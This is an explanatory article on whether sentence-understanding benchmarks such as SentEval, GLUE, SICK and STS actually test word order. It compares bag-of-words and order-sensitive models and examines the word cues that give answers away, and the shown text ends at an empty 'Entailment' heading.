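# Do sentence benchmarks test word order? Why bag-of-words models can match order-sensitive ones

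## What are bag-of-words models, and when does meaning depend on word order?

A bag-of-words model is a language model or classifier that represents a sentence by which words occur and how many times each occurs, ignoring their order. It therefore treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same input. These models take little compute to train and run, and on many standard tests of sentence understanding they have scored about as well as models that use word order. This is surprising because English grammar relies so much on word order. Hill, Cho and Korhonen (2016) noticed this while comparing a range of models in *Learning Distributed Representations of Sentences from Unlabelled Data*. They suggested that sentences whose meaning depends on word order may be rare, or that the tests may contain too few of them.

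### Order-blind models

The defining property is permutation invariance. A function f of the words w₁, …, wₙ is permutation-invariant if

f(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = f(any reordering of w₁, w₂, …, wₙ).

A model with this property is order-blind, and "bag-of-words model" here means any order-blind model, however elaborate. The most common kind averages word vectors. A static word vector is a list of numbers that stands for a word and stays the same in every sentence. Real ones have hundreds of numbers; two will do here, with invented values:

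- dog = (4, 1)
- bites = (0, 3)
- man = (2, 5)

For "dog bites man", the sum is (4+0+2, 1+3+5) = (6, 9), and dividing by three gives (2, 3). For "man bites dog", the sum is (2+0+4, 5+3+1) = (6, 9), so the average is also (2, 3). This average is a sentence embedding, a single list of numbers that represents a whole sentence, and it is identical for both sentences.

Once the word vectors have been averaged, no later processing can recover the word order. In *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification*, Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues (2015) fed the average through several more neural-network layers. The extra layers help when two averages differ slightly, as when "despised" replaces "loved" in a film review, because each layer can magnify the difference. They can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" because the two averages are identical.

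An order-blind model can still be complex. *Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) proved that every permutation-invariant function on sets drawn from a countable stock of elements has the form ρ(Σφ(x)), which means transforming each element separately with φ, adding the results, and applying some function ρ to the sum. For sentences, if each word in the vocabulary has its own slot and φ puts a 1 in that slot, the sum is a table of word counts. An order-blind model's output depends only on those counts, so some function ρ of the table can produce it. Because ρ can be arbitrarily complicated, a bag-of-words model can in principle respond to the combination of "not" and "good" in one sentence, but not to which came first.

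### How other models take in order

An order-sensitive model is one whose output can change when the same words are reordered. Recurrent networks are order-sensitive because they read a sentence one word at a time, updating a running state by the same learned rule at each step. Suppose the rule is "halve the old state, then add the new word's vector" (real networks learn a more complicated one). With the vectors above, "dog bites man" takes the state from (4, 1) to (2, 3.5) to (3, 6.75), while "man bites dog" ends at (4.5, 3.75). The vectors of earlier words are halved more times, so the final state depends on word order.

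Transformers, the architecture behind BERT and the GPT models, process the words in parallel. Each layer replaces every word's vector with a weighted mix of the vectors in the sentence, and the weights come from comparing the vectors with one another, without regard to position. Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021), in *Position Information in Transformers*, show that reordering the input of a transformer without position information reorders the output vectors in the same way and leaves them otherwise unchanged. Averaging those outputs therefore gives a bag-of-words model, no matter how many layers the transformer has. To make the model sensitive to word order, designers add position information. The simplest method adds to each word's vector a second vector representing the word's place in the sentence. Another method adjusts the weights according to how far apart two words are.

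GPT-style transformers are an exception because they can use word order without a positional signal. They compute each word's representation only from that word and the words before it, so a word's position determines how much of the text it can use. Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, states as a theorem that no transformer without a positional signal can solve an order-sensitive task. The theorem is too broad, because its proof requires each word's representation to use every other word. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) contains a proof that GPT-style attention is sensitive to word order. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, trained small transformers of this kind without position encodings on tasks such as reversing strings of digits, generally with over 90%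 accuracy.

Averaging word vectors discards word order when the vectors are static, but not necessarily when they are contextual. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2024) point out in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* that averaged static vectors are identical for "dog chased human" and "human chased dog". BERT computes each word's output vector from the words around it, so "dog" can get different vectors as chaser and as chased, and the average can differ between the two sentences. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) uses static vectors so that shuffling a text changes the order of the vectors but not the vectors themselves.

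A bag-of-words model can also be mistaken for an order-sensitive one. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2025) extracts one fixed vector per word from a trained transformer, refines these vectors, and averages them at run time. The finished model is still a bag of words, even though its vectors came from a transformer.

### What order does in English

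English word order makes a string of words grammatical and shows which of several possible meanings the speaker intended. These two functions are easy to confuse. The words in "The dog bit the man" have 60 distinct orderings, two of which are ordinary English statements with different meanings. Most of the other 58 are ungrammatical, such as "man the bit dog the", and a reader will notice that well before considering who bit whom.

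A model could be very good at detecting scrambled sentences but very bad at telling apart two grammatical sentences with the same words. Order-dependent meaning therefore refers here to the part of a sentence's meaning that changes when the same words are put in a different grammatical order. Many grammatical reorderings barely change the meaning, as with "suddenly the cat ran" and "the cat suddenly ran". With a symmetrical verb, even swapping the subject and object keeps the meaning the same, since if Anna married Ben, Ben married Anna.

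When word order determines meaning, it most obviously determines who acts and who is acted on. "The cat chased the mouse" and "the mouse chased the cat" use the same words but swap these roles. Dufter and colleagues note that relative order is what counts here. Putting "suddenly" at the front of the first sentence moves every other word one place along but hardly affects the meaning, because "cat" still comes before "chased" and "mouse" after it.

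Word order also determines scope, which is how much of the sentence a word like "not", "only" or "every" applies to. "I did not say you should go" and "I did say you should not go" contain the same seven words, but only the second reports advice against going. Order matters for quantifiers too: "many people know few languages" means that knowing few languages is common, while "few people know many languages" means that knowing many is rare.

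Word order also helps show attachment, which is the link between a modifier and the word it modifies. "A red cup on a white table" and "a white cup on a red table" use the same words but describe different things. Sometimes order only narrows the possible attachments. In "the man with the telescope saw the girl", the man has the telescope, but in "the man saw the girl with the telescope", either of them might.

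The meaning of a comparison depends on word order. "Anna is taller than Ben" reverses when the names are swapped. Swapping the cities in "from Paris to Rome" reverses the direction, and swapping the verbs in "she ate before she slept" reverses the order of events.

### The standard tasks

Most of the evidence about bag-of-words models comes from six kinds of task. The sample items below are from *SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018).

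| Task | Main datasets | Sample item | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | MRPC, QQP | "The procedure is generally performed in the second or third trimester." / "The technique is used during the second and, occasionally, third trimester of pregnancy." | paraphrase |
| Sentiment | MR, SST | "Too slow for a younger crowd, too shallow for an older one." | negative |
| Subjectivity | SUBJ | "A movie that doesn't aim too high, but doesn't need to." | subjective |
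| Question type | TREC | "What are the twin cities?" | location (city) |
| Relatedness | SICK, STS | "A man is singing a song and playing the guitar" / "A man is opening a package that contains headphones" | 1.6 out of 5 |
| Entailment | SICK, SNLI, MNLI, RTE | "A small girl wearing a pink jacket is riding on a carousel." / "The carousel is moving." | entailment |

MRPC (the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus) pairs sentences from online news, and QQP pairs questions from the website Quora. MR and SST consist of film reviews. TREC sorts questions into six broad types by the kind of answer they require. In the relatedness sets, people rated how close two sentences are in meaning. SICK has about 10,000 such pairs, and STS is a series of yearly collections from sources such as headlines, forums and image captions. In entailment tasks, a model must decide whether a premise implies a hypothesis,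 contradicts it, or does neither. SICK also has entailment labels. SNLI is much larger, at 570,000 pairs, and MNLI draws its premises from ten kinds of source, including fiction and transcribed speech. RTE merges "contradicts" and "neither" into one label.

Researchers usually run these datasets together. SentEval is a toolkit that bundles most of them and applies one fixed procedure, so that results from different papers are comparable. It tests only sentence embeddings. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine existing datasets and can be used to test any kind of model, including one that processes both sentences of a pair together. The nine include SST, MRPC, QQP, an STS set, MNLI, RTE and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a string of words is a grammatical English sentence. Word order matters a great deal in CoLA, but only for grammar, so a bag-of-words model's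 failure there doesn't show that it can't tell who bit whom.

GLUE also includes a hand-built diagnostic set of 1,100 entailment examples. Its tags cover many of the phenomena discussed in the previous section: core arguments (roughly, roles), prepositional phrases, negation and quantifiers. Wang and colleagues provide the set for analysing errors, and it does not count towards the main score.

MTEB is the broadest of the collections, and the one on which developers of current embedding models report scores. It began with 58 datasets of eight types, adding search, clustering and others to the older similarity and classification tasks (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, *MTEB*, 2022). The current English version has 41 datasets of seven types, according to *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026). A multilingual extension, *MMTEB* (2025), has more than 500 tasks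 in over 1,000 languages.

### Three ways of scoring a model

One way to test a sentence embedding model is to keep its weights fixed and train a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, on its sentence vectors and the correct labels. For a pair of sentences with embeddings u and v, SentEval gives the classifier u, v, and the entry-by-entry absolute differences |u − v| and products u∗v. If the sentences contain the same words with the roles swapped, an order-blind model produces u = v, so the classifier gets the same input as it would for a sentence paired with itself.

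A second procedure trains nothing. It computes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, a measure of how nearly they point the same way:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The model's score is the correlation between these cosines and the human ratings across all pairs. An order-blind model gives any role swap a cosine of exactly 1, the maximum, regardless of how people rate the pair.

The third is fine-tuning, which trains the model's own weights on the task along with the classifier on top. A fine-tuned model can learn whatever features help with the task, whereas a frozen embedding must already contain them.

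The same dataset can be scored in different ways. Hill and colleagues scored SICK relatedness by cosine similarity, while SentEval trains a predictor on top of the embeddings, so two "SICK relatedness" figures may not measure the same thing.

### Meaning, label and model

"Does word order matter?" can be a question about a sentence, about a dataset or about a model, and the answers need not agree.

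One review in the table reads, "Too slow for a younger crowd, too shallow for an older one." Swapping "younger" and "older" changes the meaning, so that the older crowd would find it too slow and the younger crowd too shallow. The label stays the same because the review is still negative. The sentence's meaning depends on word order, but the sentence is not order-critical as an item in a sentiment test. An item is order-critical if reordering its words would change the correct answer. Cirrincione draws a similar line between order-sensitive tasks and "bag-of-words tasks", but counts a task as order-sensitive if reordering changes the answer with any positive probability. A task could meet that standard with only a handful of such items in ten thousand, and a bag-of-words model could still score close to 100% on it.

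An order-blind model can still get an order-critical item right. Such a model must give "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same answer, so if a test includes both, with different labels, the model gets at most one of them right. If the test includes only the first, the model may well get it right, since that sentence describes the more common event.

Whether a model *uses* word order is a third question. A bag-of-words model can't. A recurrent network or a transformer with position information can, but it may not have learned to if its training didn't require it, and we can't tell from a high score on a test with few order-critical items. Hill and colleagues' two explanations concern the first two questions. Order-critical sentences may be rare in the language itself, or the datasets may test them inadequately. A third possibility is that the order-sensitive models in the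 comparison made little use of word order.

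## How well have bag-of-words models done against order-sensitive ones?

### The 2016 comparison

Hill and colleagues compared 21 models to find the best way of learning sentence embeddings without hand-labelled data. Most of the models learned from the same 70 million sentences from over 7,000 books. Only one paragraph of their discussion covers word order.

Ten of the models are order-sensitive. All are recurrent networks, and they differ mainly in their training task. SkipThought reads a sentence and predicts the sentences on either side of it. Four autoencoders are trained to reproduce a sentence. Two of them restore it from a damaged copy, in which about one word in ten is missing and one pair of neighbouring words in ten is swapped. Two more networks translate English into French or German. Two DictRep networks read a dictionary definition and predict the word vector of the term it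 defines, and CaptionRep reads the caption of a photograph and predicts a vector for the image.

Another ten are order-blind, or nearly so. Three are bag-of-words versions of DictRep and CaptionRep. Two add up static word vectors. The two FastSent models add up word vectors trained to predict the words in neighbouring sentences. Two versions of Paragraph Vector learn a vector for each sentence by using it to predict the sentence's words. One of these predicts each word from the few before it, so it isn't strictly order-blind, but Hill and colleagues class it as insensitive to order. The crudest model is TF-IDF, which counts the words in a sentence and gives rarer words more weight. The 21st model, C-PHRASE, was trained on three times as much text using a parser, and the tallies below exclude it.

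Hill and colleagues tested every model on six classification tasks by training a logistic regression on its frozen embeddings. The tasks were MRPC, MR, SUBJ, TREC, CR (product reviews) and MPQA (short phrases, such as "don't want", labeled as positive or negative opinions). For relatedness, they used SICK and the 2014 STS collection, scoring both by cosine similarity.

On the six classification tasks, the order-sensitive models averaged 76.3 and the order-blind ones 76.6. On relatedness, the order-blind models had an average correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.42 for the recurrent networks.

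Hill and colleagues offered two explanations. They suggested that sentences may rarely need word order once a model has enough information about the words. For example, a model with a lot of information about dogs, men and biting can predict who probably bit whom. The other explanation was that the tests don't adequately cover meaning that depends on word order, and they thought the TF-IDF result supported it. TF-IDF doesn't represent what words mean, so it treats "dog" as no closer to "puppy" than to "Tuesday". Yet its mean over the six tasks is 80.7, second only to SkipThought's 83.8.

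TF-IDF's results on the classification tasks are good evidence that order-blind models don't need rich word vectors to do well there. They are weaker evidence that the tests are unrepresentative, because if order-critical sentences were rare in English generally, a representative sample would also be easy for a model that counts words. The classifier also helps TF-IDF by learning from the labels which words matter. On relatedness, where nothing is trained on the ratings, TF-IDF scores 0.58 on STS and 0.52 on SICK, while the best order-blind model scores 0.67 and 0.61.

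### What the averages conceal

The difference between 76.3 and 76.6 is too small to be meaningful. Averaging the accuracies in the results table of Hill and colleagues gives slightly different figures, 75.9 and 76.1, and both depend heavily on which models are included. The order-sensitive mean rises to 77.1 without the CaptionRep network, which learned only from image captions, and the order-blind mean rises to 78.0 without the two Paragraph Vector models.

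The models differ in much more than their use of word order. SkipThought produces embeddings of 4,800 numbers after two weeks of training on a GPU, while FastSent produces embeddings of 100 numbers after about two hours on a CPU.

Comparing the best model of each kind on each task gives order more credit:

| Task | Best order-sensitive model | Best order-blind model |
|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 76.4, autoencoder with damaged input | 73.7, DictRep |
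| MR (film reviews) | 76.5, SkipThought | 76.7, DictRep with ready-made word vectors |
| CR (product reviews) | 80.1, SkipThought | 79.2, TF-IDF |
| SUBJ (subjectivity) | 93.6, SkipThought | 90.7, DictRep with ready-made word vectors |
| MPQA (opinion) | 87.1, SkipThought | 87.2, DictRep with ready-made word vectors |
| TREC (question type) | 92.2, SkipThought | 85.0, TF-IDF |

Bag-of-words and order-sensitive models score within a point of each other on the three opinion tasks. The order-sensitive models lead by almost three points on paraphrase and subjectivity, and by seven on question type (TREC). TREC alone accounts for about two-fifths of SkipThought's total lead over TF-IDF.

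These leads may not come from word order. A cleaner comparison keeps the training objective the same and changes only the encoder, the part of the model that turns words into an embedding. DictRep and CaptionRep allow this because each has a bag-of-words version and a recurrent network version, with the same training data and vector sizes. FastSent and SkipThought are less closely matched. Both learn from neighbouring sentences, but their embeddings differ greatly in size.

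| Training objective | Six-task mean, order-blind / recurrent | STS, order-blind / recurrent | SICK, order-blind / recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition to word vector (DictRep) | 77.3 / 75.6 | 0.62 / 0.49 | 0.57 / 0.49 |
| The same, with ready-made word vectors | 80.5 / 76.0 | 0.67 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.49 |
| Caption to image vector (CaptionRep) | 70.9 / 65.1 | 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.56 / 0.53 |
| Sentence to neighbouring sentences (FastSent / SkipThought) | 77.9 / 83.8 | 0.63 / 0.27 | 0.61 / 0.57 |

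In the three closely matched pairs, the bag-of-words model scores higher on every average. It also scores higher on 15 of the 18 individual classification results and ties on one. The recurrent network scores higher only on TREC with DictRep, by two points, and on MPQA with CaptionRep, by 0.2 points.

A network probably gains little on these objectives by learning word order. The words of a definition usually identify the term even when jumbled, so a recurrent network has to fit extra weights for little benefit. The pairs therefore show that the ability to read order doesn't help by itself, but not how much a network would gain if its training rewarded using order.

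In the SkipThought row, the order-sensitive model did better on classification. Hill and colleagues attribute SkipThought's success on TREC to its objective, because a question's type depends on its answer, and the answer tends to come in the next sentence. But FastSent also learned from neighbouring sentences and scored only 76.8 on TREC, so the objective can't be the whole explanation. That leaves SkipThought's encoder, its much larger embedding, or both to explain the rest.

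Part of the gap on relatedness comes from the scoring method. SkipThought, the autoencoders and the translation networks all learn by passing the embedding to a second network, which can extract information in ways that cosine similarity can't. Hill and colleagues give this as one reason such models do well with a classifier and badly without one. It would account for SkipThought's 0.27 on STS, but not for the results of the DictRep networks, which learned to place their output close to a target vector and still trail their bag-of-words counterparts by 0.13.

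### Similarity, and training on a different kind of text

Word averaging had already outperformed recurrent networks in a more tightly controlled experiment. In *Towards Universal Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings*, Wieting, Bansal and colleagues (2015) trained six kinds of model on the same three million phrase pairs from the Paraphrase Database, an automatically built collection. All six started from the same word vectors, produced embeddings of 300 numbers, and learned to give paraphrases a higher cosine similarity than non-paraphrases. The models ranged in complexity from an average of the word vectors to an LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps in its running state.

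On held-out phrases from the same database, the LSTM did slightly better than averaging, with a correlation of 61.3 against 60.0 (these papers multiply correlations by 100). On 22 sentence-similarity datasets from other sources, including SICK and four years of STS, averaging did much better, with a mean of 65.7 against 55.7 for the stronger of two LSTM versions and 49.2 for the weaker. Wieting and colleagues report a margin of 16.5 points over the best LSTM, but by their own scores that is the margin over the weaker version.

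Another of the models is a recurrent network whose starting weights make it compute a plain average. Training penalized changes to those weights, but the network could still learn about word order where that helped. Its mean over the 22 datasets was also 65.7, so anything it learned about order did not improve its overall score.

Wieting and colleagues looked for a problem in their setup that could explain the LSTM's poor results and didn't find one. The LSTM did worse than averaging on sentences of every length, so the move from short phrases to full sentences wasn't the cause. It fitted the training data about as closely as averaging did, which suggests that it wasn't overfitting. They had also tried more settings for it than for the simpler models.

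Two years later, Wieting and Gimpel (2017), in *Revisiting Recurrent Networks for Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings*, closed the LSTM's gap with word averaging. Training on pairs of whole sentences from Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia, instead of on phrase fragments, cut the gap from 13.5 points to 9.1. Averaging the LSTM's hidden states, instead of using only the last one, brought it within a point of word averaging. Finally, they blanked out random parts of the word vectors during training and scrambled the words of some training sentences. The LSTM then scored 68.6 and word averaging 68.4.

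Wieting and Gimpel introduced scrambling to make the network rely more on which words occur and less on their order. On its own, scrambling raised the original LSTM's score from 59.3 to 65.1, so the recurrent network matched averaging largely by becoming more like a bag-of-words model. When trained on human similarity scores, it still scored lower than averaging on STS, at 76.5 to 80.7. A hybrid that uses an LSTM to set how much of each word vector to keep, then averages the results, did slightly better than either, at 81.6.

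The improved LSTM had some successes, notably on a 2013 set of paired dictionary definitions, where it scored 81.2 against 72.8 for averaging. Averaging overrated pairs such as "the act of preserving or protecting something" and "the act of decreasing or reducing something", which share most of their words but which people rated 0.4 out of 5 for similarity. Wieting and Gimpel also found that averaging overrates pairs that differ in "key semantic roles", such as a lamb looking at the camera and a cat looking at the camera. In both examples the sentences contain different words, so an order-blind model could in principle tell them apart by weighting the right words more heavily. Neither example is a role swap or shows that the LSTM used order to work out who did what.

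Its own typical mistake was to overrate the similarity of sentences with the same grammatical pattern. It gave "three men in suits sitting at a table" and "two women in the kitchen looking at a object" a similarity of 3.33, while people gave them 0. This fits what Wieting and Gimpel suggest, that recurrent networks learn the general character of the word sequences they train on and do worse when the test sentences are built differently.

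An earlier experiment with quiz questions had a similar result. Iyyer and colleagues compared their deep averaging network, which passes an average of word vectors through further layers, with a network that combines words along the sentence's grammatical tree. Trained on quiz questions alone, the tree-based network answered 73.7% correctly and the averaging network 71.8%. They then added to the training data 53,000 Wikipedia sentences, whose grammar is quite unlike that of quiz questions such as "Identify this British author who wrote *Wuthering Heights*". The averaging network rose to 77.1%, but the tree-based one rose only to 73.9%. A keyword search system with the same Wikipedia text did best, at 77.5%.

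Averaging can also do better without any further training of the word vectors. Arora, Liang and Ma (2017), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, multiply each word vector by

a / (a + p(w)),

where p(w) is the word's frequency and a is a small constant, 0.001 in their main experiments. A word that makes up 5% of all text gets a weight of about 0.02, and a word that occurs once in 100,000 gets about 0.99. After averaging, they subtract the main component that the sentence embeddings have in common, which mostly reflects very frequent words. With ordinary GloVe vectors, a widely used set of static word vectors, this raised the STS 2014 score from 54.2 to 68.5. The stronger LSTM of Wieting and colleagues had scored 59.8.

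But Arora and colleagues took that LSTM score from the earlier paper, so their result isn't independent evidence that recurrent networks do worse. The improved LSTM of 2017 scored 75.8 on the same collection. It also beat the best version of the weighted average, which starts from better word vectors, on five of the six groups of datasets they have in common, all except SICK.

### Sentiment and entailment

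Order-sensitive models had their clearest early win on sentiment. When Wieting and colleagues trained their models directly on SST film reviews, the LSTM labelled 89.2% correctly and word averaging 83.0%. The same LSTM scored lower than averaging on SICK similarity and SICK entailment, so its lead on sentiment doesn't show that it is a better model in general.

Some of that lead comes from the way a recurrent network transforms its input, which a plain average doesn't do, rather than from word order. Iyyer and colleagues designed the deep averaging network to separate the two advantages. Adding layers on top of the average raised accuracy on SST from 83.6% to 86.3% without any information about order. The best order-sensitive model in their comparison, a convolutional network that processes short runs of neighbouring words, scored 88.1% and took 18 times as long to train. When the task was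 to choose among five grades of sentiment, the deep averaging network scored 47.7% and a tree-structured LSTM 50.6%. The order-sensitive models therefore lead by two or three points, and perhaps some of that comes from order.

Negation is the obvious place to look for a benefit from word order. Iyyer and colleagues collected 92 SST sentences that contain both a negation and a contrasting word such as "but". On the 48 positive ones, the deep averaging network, which ignores word order, was right 37.5% of the time and a deep tree-based network 41.7%, a difference of two sentences. Both classified "the movie was not bad" as negative. The tree-based network had access to word order and grammar but made nearly the same mistakes, as one would expect if order-sensitive models sometimes make little use of order.

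Results on entailment depend on how the models were trained. When Wieting and colleagues trained each model on SICK's own entailment examples, word averaging scored 84.6% and the better LSTM 83.2%. In *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks* (2018), Perone, Silveira and Paula tested frozen embeddings on the same dataset. Plain averages of static vectors scored about 79%, while InferSent, a recurrent model that reads each sentence in both directions, scored 86.4%.

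InferSent had two advantages besides word order. It had already trained on entailment, using SNLI and MNLI, and its embeddings have 4,096 numbers, while the plain averages have 300. Larger embeddings can help even order-blind models. Wieting and colleagues raised one such model from 80.2% to 83.1% on SICK entailment by enlarging its embeddings from 300 numbers to 2,400. Perone and colleagues also tested a model that joins several kinds of average into an embedding of 3,600 numbers. It reached 83.5%, slightly above the transformer version of Google's Universal Sentence Encoder (83.3%) and about three points below InferSent.

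Perone and colleagues got the best score on five of nine classification tasks by averaging word vectors from ELMo, a recurrent language model. They call this a "bag-of-words" approach and report that it beat dedicated sentence encoders on many tasks. But ELMo's vectors are contextual, so the average still depends on word order, and the result is a win for an order-sensitive model. One of the paper's tests confirms that the average retains information about order. The task is to detect whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, as in "This is my Eve Christmas", and guessing gives 50%. The ELMo average scored 85%, while averages of static vectors scored between 41% and 50%.

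The Universal Sentence Encoder has two versions. The one that takes less compute is a deep averaging network, but it averages vectors for pairs of adjacent words as well as for single words, so it receives some information about order. It scored 60% on the swapped-words test. The transformer version beat it on all nine classification tasks, scoring 86.1% against 80.3% on SST, 83.3% against 80.4% on SICK entailment, and 93.8% against 89.6% on TREC, though the margin on MRPC was only half a point. This is the reverse of the DictRep and CaptionRep results, where the bag-of-words version nearly always won, and it rules out any general claim that order-sensitive encoders gain nothing on the standard tasks. It is unclear how much of the transformer's lead comes from word order, because a transformer can also use the other words in a sentence to interpret each word, whatever order they come in.

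## Which words give away the answers in the standard tasks?

A lexical cue is any property of an item's words, other than their order, that helps predict the correct answer. It can be a single word, such as "dull" in a film review, or a count, such as the number of words two sentences share. All six kinds of task have such cues, and some of the strongest come from the way researchers collected the sentences.

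Word order may still matter in a task where some words are a strong cue to the answer. If the words alone give 90% accuracy, a model might need order to get the remaining 10% right. But the stronger the cue, the less we can infer from a high score about whether a model used order.

### Sentiment

Many words in film reviews are positive or negative on their own. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) measured how much one such word reveals about a review's label in SST-2, the GLUE version of SST, which has only positive and negative labels. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, and took 523 reviews that it still labelled correctly after each of five random shuffles of its words. They found the most important word in each review with LIME, a method that blanks out random sets of words and estimates how much each word adds to the model's confidence in its answer.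 They looked that word up in a lexicon of about 6,800 positive and negative words.

The lexicon listed 300 of the 523 words, and 293 of those matched their review's label. All 174 positive words came from positive reviews, and 119 of the 126 negative words came from negative ones.

Pham and colleagues conclude that a single word can predict at least 60% of SST-2 labels. Their count directly supports only about a third, or 293 of the 872 reviews in the development set (the items held back from training to check a model). The 60% figure assumes that words missing from the lexicon predict labels just as well. With a larger lexicon, the count rises to 367 reviews, or 42% of the set.

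The method is also somewhat circular. LIME picks the word that most supports the model's answer, and the model was right about all 523 reviews, so in a mixed review it skips words that suggest the wrong answer. Someone with only the lexicon wouldn't know which word to look up. TF-IDF with a classifier that has to learn which words matter scored 73.7% on MR, compared with 76.7% for the best model in Hill and colleagues' comparison. Whole reviews contain more cues. In *A Sentimental Education* (2004), Pang and Lee classified 87% of full-length film reviews correctly using only a list of which words occurred in each.

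Word order matters most to sentiment when a review contains both positive and negative words. "It's good, not bad" and "it's bad, not good" use the same words, and so do "slow at first but gripping by the end" and "gripping at first but slow by the end". A bag-of-words model must give both phrases in each pair the same label. The 523 reviews don't show how common such cases are, because they exclude the third of correctly labelled reviews whose predicted label changed in at least one shuffle.

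Some words are misleading for reasons unrelated to word order. Pang and Lee give the example "The protagonist tries to protect her good name", which contains "good" but expresses no opinion of the film.

### Subjectivity and question type

Pang and Lee labelled the sentences in SUBJ by the website they came from, rather than one by one. They needed a large set of examples to train a filter that would remove plot description from film reviews. For the subjective class, they collected 5,000 review snippets from Rotten Tomatoes, such as "bold, imaginative, and impossible to resist". For the objective class, they took 5,000 sentences from plot summaries on the Internet Movie Database, which they describe as only "mostly" objective.

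Reviewers and writers of plot summaries use different words, so a very simple classifier can tell their sentences apart. Pang and Lee trained a Naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word separately. It classified 92% of sentences correctly using only the presence or absence of single words. SkipThought, the best model on this task in the 2016 comparison, scored 93.6%.

Reordering a sentence would rarely change its label in SUBJ. "The detective hunts the killer" and "the killer hunts the detective" describe different films, but both belong in a plot summary. A model could therefore get who does what wrong in every sentence and still score well.

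In TREC, question words help give away the answer type. The answer is usually a person for "who", a place for "where" and a number for "how many". "What" and "which" are less informative, but the main noun after them usually determines the type, as in "what city". A classifier trained on word counts can learn both cues, and TF-IDF scored 85.0%. Adding up static word vectors scored only 82.2%, perhaps because TF-IDF gives "who" its own feature, while a sum blends it with the other words.

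Word order helps identify the main noun when there are several candidates. For example, "What is the name of the city's mayor?" asks for a person, while "What is the name of the mayor's city?" asks for a place. Questions like these may explain part of SkipThought's seven-point lead over TF-IDF on TREC, but SkipThought also uses learned word vectors, which can represent similarities in meaning that TF-IDF does not capture.

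### Paraphrase

The obvious cue in a paraphrase task is how many words the two sentences share. In one MRPC pair, one sentence is "My decision today is not based on any one event" and the other reports that Governor Rowland said his decision was "not based on any one event". The shared words make it easy to label this pair a paraphrase.

Word overlap seems to be a fairly weak cue in MRPC as a whole. Of the 408 pairs in its development set, 279 are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "paraphrase" gets 68% right. TF-IDF scored 73.6% on MRPC in the 2016 comparison, only about five points better. A sentence-pair classifier usually receives the products and differences of the two sentences' vectors. With TF-IDF, a product is above zero only for a word the sentences share, and a difference is above zero only for a word with unequal counts. The TF-IDF score is therefore roughly what a carefully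 weighted measure of overlap can achieve. The gain is probably small because the two sentences in a news pair tend to report the same event and share many words even when they aren't paraphrases.

The best order-sensitive model in that comparison scored 76.4%, which is also only about eight points above the score from always giving the same answer. When all the models are this close to that baseline, a near-tie between order-blind and order-sensitive ones isn't good evidence that order is irrelevant to paraphrase.

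Always answering "not duplicate" is right for 63% of the QQP development set, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa gets 91%. Word order can decide whether two questions are duplicates. "How do I convert euros to dollars?" and "How do I convert dollars to euros?" contain the same words but need different answers. A collection of questions that people happened to ask may not contain many such pairs, though they are easy to invent and researchers have since built datasets of them.

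### Relatedness

SICK is an instructive case because its designers tried to prevent word matching from working. Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014), in *SemEval-2014 Task 1*, describe how they started from captions of photographs and descriptions of short videos, simplified them, and made up to three variants of each. From "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" they made:

- "A sea turtle is hunting for food", which has a similar meaning;
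- "A sea turtle is not hunting for fish", which contradicts it;
- "A fish is hunting for a turtle in the sea", which has most of the same words but a different meaning.

They paired the original sentences with these variants, and added pairs of unrelated sentences.

SICK contains some pairs where word order clearly matters, such as the one that swaps roles so that a fish hunts a turtle. People noticed the difference when rating such pairs, giving "Two children are lying in the snow and are making snow angels" and "Two angels are making snow on the lying children" a relatedness of only 2.9 on a five-point scale.

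Even so, Marelli and colleagues found that plain word overlap correlated at 0.63 with the human ratings, while the best of the 17 systems in their competition reached 0.83. Overlap probably does this well because of the easy pairs at either end of the scale. Unrelated sentences share few words and get low ratings, near-paraphrases share many and get high ones, and there are too few role swaps to undo that pattern.

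*CECL* (Bestgen, 2014) uses two methods that do not combine word meanings into a sentence meaning. The first finds the most similar word in the other sentence for each word and averages those similarities, which gave a correlation of 0.70. The second lists the words that occur more often in one sentence than in the other and learns from training examples how much each difference matters. Together, the two methods reached a correlation of 0.78 and tied for sixth place.

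The way SICK was built helps explain why a list of differences works. Bestgen took pairs that differ by a single substitution, such as "man" for "woman", and averaged the ratings for each substitution in one part of the data. The average for "man" and "woman" was 3.6 over 16 pairs. These averages predicted the ratings of 92 other pairs with a correlation of 0.83, whatever the rest of the sentence was about. Bestgen suggests that the raters may sometimes have judged only the difference between two sentences, although the result doesn't prove this.

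In the STS collections, word overlap predicts human similarity ratings better for some sources of sentences than for others. Hill and colleagues report how well the cosine similarity of TF-IDF vectors, a weighted measure of overlap, correlates with human ratings for each source in STS 2014. The correlation was 0.72 on image captions, 0.48 on news and 0.40 on forum posts. People describing similar pictures tend to use the same nouns, as in "A woman riding a brown horse" and "A young girl riding a brown horse", which were rated 4.4 out of 5. News sentences can be close in meaning with fewer words in common. "Mexico wishes to guarantee citizens' safety" and "Mexico wishes to avoid more violence" were rated 4.

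The best models on forum posts (a correlation of 0.49) and image captions (0.78) were both bag-of-words models. They improved on TF-IDF by representing which different words have similar meanings, so a low correlation for word overlap doesn't mean that word order would supply the missing information.

### Entailment

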